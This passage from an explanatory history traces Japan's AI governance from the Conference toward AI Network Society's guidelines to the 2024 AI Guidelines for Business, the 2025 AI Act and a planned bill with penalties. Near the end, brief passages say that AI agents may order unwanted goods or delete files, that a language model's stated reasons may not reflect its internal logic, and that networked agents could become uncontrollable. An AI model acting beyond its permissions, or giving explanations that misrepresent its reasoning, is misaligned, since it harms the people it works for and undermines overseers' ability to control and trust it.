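Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018), in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, compared 27 sets of AI principles, including MIC's drafts for developers and for users. They searched for words related to ten topics, such as fairness, privacy and safety, and found that the sets usually shared a vocabulary. But a word search can mislead when the same word is used in different senses. Zeng and colleagues grouped "collaboration" with partnership and dialogue, which are relations between people, while the Conference used it for connections between AI systems.

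Three texts from outside government ministries illustrate the problem:

- **The EU expert group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (April 2019).** An expert group that the European Commission had set up wrote these for those who develop and use AI. It derived four principles from fundamental rights and turned them into seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and accountability. Unlike the Conference in 2017, it added an assessment list, which organisations could try out on their own systems.
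- **IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (first edition, March 2019).** This is guidance for the people who design and build autonomous systems. It has eight general principles, among them well-being, people's control over their data, and awareness of misuse. IEEE connected it to a series of technical standards, so that engineers would have something more definite to follow than a principle.
- **The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's *Ethical Guidelines* (2017).** This is a professional code for the society's own members, and it covers their conduct as researchers, including self-improvement. Its oddest provision is that AI must itself follow the code in order to become "a member or a quasi-member of society". The R&D Guidelines place no such duty on machines.

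The EU text is the strongest alternative to the Japanese drafts as a source for the OECD. The EU's expert group used the phrase "trustworthy AI" in the title of a draft in December 2018, three months before the OECD committee approved its "principles for responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". None of the nine Japanese principles contains the word "trustworthy". Two Commission officials also sat on AIGO. This isn't proof of EU influence either, because in May 2018 the OECD had already given AIGO the task of fostering trust in AI.

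IEEE's first edition and the final EU guidelines both came out after the committee approved the draft in mid-March 2019, so only their earlier versions could have helped to shape it. The Japanese government also adopted the Social Principles after the approval, on 29 March, and the Conference finished the Utilization Guidelines in August. From Japan, AIGO could therefore have used only the 2017 draft, the 2018 draft and what Sudo and Hirano told it about the Cabinet Office's discussions.

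The Japanese drafts were not independent of the other codes either. Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, was also a member of the Conference. Experts were borrowing from one another, and Japan was probably one of several contributors to a shared set of ideas.

The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Report 2020 (Outline)* (2020) states that the OECD's practical guidance on applying the principles, first published in February 2020, reflected the Utilization Guidelines. This is again Japan's own account, but it is plausible, because far fewer governments had written detailed advice for users than had written principles.

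### The Social Principles at home

While MIC took its drafts abroad, the Cabinet Office was preparing a text for the whole Japanese government. Sudo chaired its study group and Hirano was a member. The resulting *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* has seven principles: human-centricity; education and literacy; privacy; security; fair competition; fairness, accountability and transparency; and innovation.

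The Social Principles share themes with the R&D Guidelines, which Kozuka had expected them to broadly resemble, but they are mainly for society as a whole, especially legislators and public administrators, so several would make little sense as instructions to a programmer. Under these principles, for example, schools should teach everyone the basics of AI and data science, no country or company should use a dominant position to collect data unfairly, and the government should reform regulations that impede the use of AI.

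Kozuka had also wondered whether the government would keep the idea of a Wisdom Network Society after the move to the Cabinet Office. The government instead used its existing slogan, "Society 5.0", and a new one, the "AI-Ready Society", meaning a society that has adapted so it can use AI effectively and safely. The government kept the Conference's commitment to human dignity.

The government also avoided the Conference's trouble with definitions by declining to define any particular technology as AI and applying the principles to "highly complex information systems in general". This was most of what Preferred Networks had asked for, although the government kept "AI" in the title.

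The Social Principles contain only a short section for developers and businesses, which states that they should establish and comply with their own principles, based on the government's. The government also wanted a quick international consensus on such principles in a non-regulatory, non-binding framework, which was also MIC's position.

This left companies with little idea of how to do what was asked of them. A bank, for example, could read that AI should treat people fairly and still not know what to check in its lending system. The Conference offered the Utilization Guidelines to help with this. In 2020 it offered the R&D Guidelines for the same purpose, although they were still formally a draft for international discussion.

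## How the guidelines were replaced and what the council does now, 2020–2026

### From principles to practice

After finishing the Utilization Guidelines in August 2019, the Conference turned from writing principles to studying how organisations applied them. According to MIC's press release *The Conference toward AI Network Society* (2020), the Conference first publicised the guidelines and discussed them with interested groups. These discussions led Sudo, the chair, to hold hearings with people who were keen to use AI safely and reliably. The Conference drew on such hearings for its annual reports from 2020 to 2022.

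MIC's *The Conference toward AI Network Society 2020 Report (Outline)* (2020) covered how companies apply principles when making decisions. The Conference called checklists essential because they make judgements about AI more uniform and easier to verify. It also wanted insurers to develop products to compensate people for harm from AI. One of its examples was a health service that retrains its model on data users enter by phone. If some users enter wrong data, the model may give bad advice, and it may be unclear whether the users or the provider is responsible.

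For the next report, the Conference heard 23 presentations, mostly from companies. Oki Electric explained how it manages AI risk, LegalForce presented its contract-review software, and the city of Aizuwakamatsu described the role of AI in its smart-city project. The Conference's *Report 2021 (Overview)* (2021) groups the lessons by theme rather than by company. Some organisations had built AI checks into their existing internal rules so that staff would accept them more easily. Some let users choose which personal data to share once they understood the risks. Many had a person confirm the AI's judgement.

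The Conference also found that many developers and service providers had written their own AI guidelines with the help of the Social Principles and the Conference's own two sets of guidelines. This is good evidence that some companies used the texts, but not that the average firm did, because the Conference had chosen these companies for their "advanced or ambitious efforts". The Conference concluded that both sets of guidelines needed a review, including of their scope and principles. The 2022 report contained that review, according to MIC's *The Conference toward AI Network Society* (2022).

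### Too many guidelines, and generative AI

METI, the economy ministry, published its own *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles* in July 2021 and a revised version in January 2022. They covered how a company should organise itself: analyse its risks, set goals, build a management system, run it, evaluate it and then analyse the risks again.

METI's advice complemented the Conference's, but companies now had four voluntary texts to consult, including the Social Principles. A manufacturer that trained an inspection system, sold it to others and used it in its own factory needed the 2017 guidelines as a developer and the 2019 guidelines as a service provider and business user. It then needed METI's text to decide who inside the company should carry out their recommendations.

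The spread of generative AI made an update more urgent. Japan chaired the G7 again in 2023 and launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of talks on advanced AI. In October the G7 leaders endorsed a code of conduct for organisations that develop such systems, and in December the ministers agreed on a wider framework, with guiding principles for everyone involved in AI. This was a much more substantial result than Japan had achieved at Takamatsu in 2016, where it obtained only an agreement to keep talking.

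The code is also voluntary, but companies can publish reports on how they follow it. Nineteen organisations, seven of them Japanese, did so in the first round in April 2025, according to One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026). By March 2026 only 25 had done so.

In Japan, MIC and the economy ministry (METI) chose to merge and update their guidelines. The Conference therefore responded to generative AI through a joint text, which it discussed for MIC while a separate panel discussed it for METI.

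### The replacement of April 2024

MIC and METI published the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, which replaced the R&D Guidelines, the Utilization Guidelines and METI's governance guidelines. The main part covers the aims and principles, including most of the Conference's principles, and long appendices explain how to apply them. The appendices also retain METI's management cycle.

There are ten common principles: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. The last three come from the Social Principles. The older principles ended up as follows:

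| Older principle | Place in the AI Guidelines for Business |
|---|---|
| Safety, security, privacy, transparency, accountability (2017 and 2019) | Still separate principles |
| Fairness (part of ethics in 2017, separate in 2019) | Still a separate principle |
| Ethics (2017); human dignity and individual autonomy (2019) | Human-centricity |
| User assistance (2017) | Human-centricity |
| Controllability (2017) | Safety |
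| Proper utilization (2019) | Safety |
| Data quality (2019) | Safety |
| Collaboration (2017 and 2019) | Innovation, as a point about interoperability |

The replacement guidelines kept much of the detail. For example, companies that connect AI to the brain or body should still take particular care, and the current worksheet refers them to debates on bioethics. Collaboration lost the most prominence, since it had been the Conference's most distinctive principle and is now a point under another heading.

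The new guidelines have three roles: AI developer, AI provider and AI business user. These come from the 2019 classification, which counted a service provider as a kind of user. A provider is now separate, which makes sense because a firm that builds AI into a product has more control over it than a customer does. Consumers are "non-business users", whom the guidelines describe but do not address. Data providers are outside the scope, although in 2019 the Conference expected them to consider the accuracy of their data.

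MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版） 別添（付属資料）概要* (2026) uses a recruitment system to show how the roles work. The developer is a company's development department, which trains a model on old application forms and hiring decisions. The company's systems and staff-development departments are the provider, recruiters across the group are business users, and applicants are non-business users. In another example, a patient whose hospital uses AI to look for cancer is also a non-business user. The Conference had called such people "indirect users" in 2018 and dropped the category in 2019, so the new guidelines effectively brought it back.

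### AI agents and a familiar risk

The ministries call the guidelines a "living document" and revise them about once a year. Version 1.1 appeared in March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. The main additions in version 1.2 concern AI agents and physical AI, according to the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026). An AI agent perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal, such as booking a trip. Physical AI takes in information through sensors and acts on the physical world, as a self-driving car or a warehouse robot does.

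Like a chatbot, an AI agent may mislead someone when it makes an error, but it may also order unwanted goods or delete files. The ministries therefore advise companies to keep a person involved in important decisions and to give agents only the permissions they need. The ministries also clarified some roles. A firm that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further) and offers the resulting system to others is both a developer and a provider.

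In their list of changes for version 1.2, MIC and METI warned developers that the reasons a language model gives are only plausible text and do not explain its internal logic. This weakens the Conference's 2019 suggestion that people use an AI system's explanations to judge its output. A reviewer who relies on such explanations could approve a bad decision with more confidence.

The guidelines also returned to the risks of networked AI systems, the Conference's main concern in 2016, when few such systems existed. In Kitahama's *The “AI Guidelines for Business (Ver1.2)” for fiscal year 2025 were published* (2026), lawyers point to a footnote on "agentic AI", in which several agents work together towards a larger goal. According to the footnote, AI systems that connect over the internet could become uncontrollable, which could create or amplify risks. The ministries left a fuller treatment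 of agentic AI for later versions.

The appendices also continue the Conference's collection of company cases, with ten companies and the city of Kobe. Among the new entries, IBM describes how a Responsible Technology Board oversees its use of AI, and Amazon Web Services describes its eight-point governance policy and its certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Other companies can copy these arrangements, but the cases do not show whether they prevent harm.

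### What the Conference does now

Until March 2025, the Conference met jointly with its AI governance committee (also called the AI Governance Study Group in English). The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) then separated them. According to MIC slides, the committee handles most of the work on the guidelines, while the Conference, its parent body, makes the important decisions, such as approving updates. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry still has its own panel, and the consultancy PwC works for both ministries.

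Before the approval of version 1.2, for example, the committee met in December 2025 and February 2026, and the secretariat consulted the Conference's members separately. The two bodies then met together online for ninety minutes on 12 March and left the final wording to Sudo and Hirano. The Conference has real authority over the text on MIC's side, but it now reviews drafts more than it writes them, and it shares the result with METI.

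The Conference had 25 members and three advisers in August 2026, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Sudo and Hirano were still chair and vice-chair. The observers came from the defence ministry, the competition authority and many other public bodies. In 2018 Kozuka thought overlaps between ministries looked like conflicts, but the Conference now gives officials from many of them a regular place to meet.

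### The AI Act of 2025

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. It is mainly a law to promote AI, and most of its 28 articles are about what the government should do. As passed, it had no penalties.

Under Article 7, the provision that matters most to companies, businesses that develop, provide or use AI must cooperate with national and local government measures. This applies even to a firm whose staff only use generative AI at work. Under Article 13, the government prepares guidelines in line with international norms. The AI Strategy Headquarters, which consists of the prime minister and the rest of the cabinet, adopted them on 19 December 2025. Their ten elements correspond to the ten principles in the AI Guidelines for Business, which One Asia Lawyers places below them as the more practical and technical text.

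MIC's minutes, *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第30回) 合同会議 議事概要* (2026), record Hirano's comments on Articles 7 and 13 at the March meeting. The government had told the Diet that Article 7 imposed only a duty to make an effort. Hirano pointed out that businesses "must cooperate", while the public and research institutions need only "strive to cooperate", so businesses clearly have the heavier duty. He added that the AI Guidelines for Business are a very important part of the guidance under Article 13.

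He is right about the wording, but a duty to cooperate with government measures does not clearly require following every recommendation in a voluntary text. The Act has given the AI Guidelines for Business more weight without making them binding.

### A standard of care?

The guidelines could also gain legal force through the courts. Kozuka told the March meeting that developers, especially of self-driving vehicles, are very worried about civil and even criminal liability. Both usually depend on negligence, and he argued that a court should find none if a developer had taken the steps that society accepts as proper. He thinks the part of the guidelines for developers describes such steps, and that the part for providers partly does too. This goes further than the "safe harbour" he suggested in 2018, which would only have helped a developer show that it had no bad motive.

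Hirano supported this by pointing out that Japan's Civil Code does not define negligence, and that courts have judged it by the general rules of society. The product liability law similarly refers to the safety a product "should ordinarily have" without defining it further. Since there are few cases on AI, courts will have to reason by analogy, and Hirano expects the steps in the guidelines to become established as one of these general rules.

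By the same argument, a voluntary text could count against companies that ignore it. Kitahama's lawyers warn that a firm may be liable if it neglects to analyse the risks of an AI agent, or recognises a serious risk but does not require human approval. The argument is convincing for specific steps such as these, but much of the text is too general for a court to tell whether a company has followed it. There are few precedents, so Kozuka and Hirano are predicting what courts will do.

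METI published separate guidance on civil liability for AI in April 2026. It distinguishes AI that assists a person's judgement from AI that people rely on or that replaces them. At the March meeting, a MIC official said the secretariat would consider how to reflect this work in the AI Guidelines for Business.

### Who uses the guidelines

The guidelines can become a general rule of society only if enough companies know and use them. In a survey of companies reported by MIC and held between 15 October and 7 November 2025, 81% of the departments that responded knew the guidelines, almost the same as the 79% of a year earlier. The share that had used them in their work on AI governance rose to 46%. These departments had mostly used them to write internal rules, inform colleagues or identify their main risks.

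These figures probably overstate how well Japanese business as a whole knows the guidelines. The respondents belonged to five industry associations, including those for deep learning, information services and AI governance. Toshiya Jitsuzumi, a member of the Conference, warned in March that these respondents were the guidelines' core audience and that ideally all of them would be using the text. He wanted MIC to present the results as showing that the work was only half done. The MIC official agreed that the sample had raised the awareness figure and hoped to include other industries in the next survey. Local governments, which the survey also covered, knew the guidelines less well.

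Jitsuzumi's reading is better because, even in a favourable sample, fewer than half of the departments had used the guidelines about a year and a half after the ministries published them.

Respondents and members of the two ministries' panels gave several reasons:

- The text is too long. One person compared it to a dictionary or reference manual, when companies want to know what to do and in what order.
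- Words such as "appropriate" are vague, and readers cannot easily tell which parts apply to them.
- Nobody enforces the guidelines, so companies that follow them should get some benefit in return.

The ministries have mainly worked on the first two complaints. METI prepared a handbook for beginners, and MIC prepared a chatbot that helps readers find the relevant passages. Fujitsu turned the ten principles into *karuta*, a traditional Japanese card game, and used it in a workshop with pupils at a girls' school. These tools make the text easier to understand but give companies little reason to follow it. The secretariat has suggested awards for good practice, though a clear ruling that compliance protects a company in court would probably be a stronger incentive.

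Companies may also find it hard to apply the guidelines because they do not know where they use AI. Hiroaki Sakuma of the AI Governance Association told the March meeting about a survey of the association's members, in which 47 of 115 companies gave valid answers. About nine in ten could not tell whether their outside partners used AI. Companies that had done more work on governance tended to be more aware of what they did not know.

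### The next update and the plan for penalties

Work on the next version of the AI Guidelines for Business began on 30 October 2026, and the ministries expect to publish it in March 2027. The members had already asked for more on agentic AI and liability. Kozuka also wanted better advice for business users without technical expertise, with separate messages for executives, front-line staff and legal departments.

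At the same time, the government is preparing to make some duties binding. Jiji Press reported on 27 November 2026 that a government panel had outlined a bill to amend the AI Act (*Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*). The bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. Jiji thought the panel had companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. According to the longer version in Tuoi Tre News (*Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties*, 2026), AI operators would also have to report serious incidents, and the government could make recommendations, issue orders, and punish businesses that disobeyed the orders.

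An earlier outline, of 18 November, was more specific about the penalties, according to *AI法見直しの骨子案* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026). They would apply to breaches of reporting duties and government orders, but developing or using AI would not itself be an offence. A provider that neglected its safety measures would face a penalty only if the government stepped in and the provider refused to comply. Foreign services would fall under the law if enough people in Japan used them. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports maximum penalties of ¥100 million for businesses and a year in prison for individuals, but neither Jiji nor the account of the earlier outline mentions these amounts.

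One reason the working group gave for the outline was that some businesses had refused to help with government investigations under the AI Act, despite their duty to cooperate. Anthropic's Japanese arm told the group that voluntary efforts by AI developers were insufficient, and it supported clear rules for the most advanced developers. Google advised against a rigid approach and against duties that apply before a company releases a system.

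The penalties would cover only a small part of what the Conference has worked on. The outline is limited to powerful AI that could cause serious disruption, for instance by helping people carry out cyberattacks or chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, or by behaving unexpectedly. A company that only builds such a system into its own product would probably have lighter duties. For most other risks, such as unfair hiring systems, the working group wanted to keep relying on existing laws and voluntary guidelines. The government intends to finalise the bill soon and submit it to the Diet.
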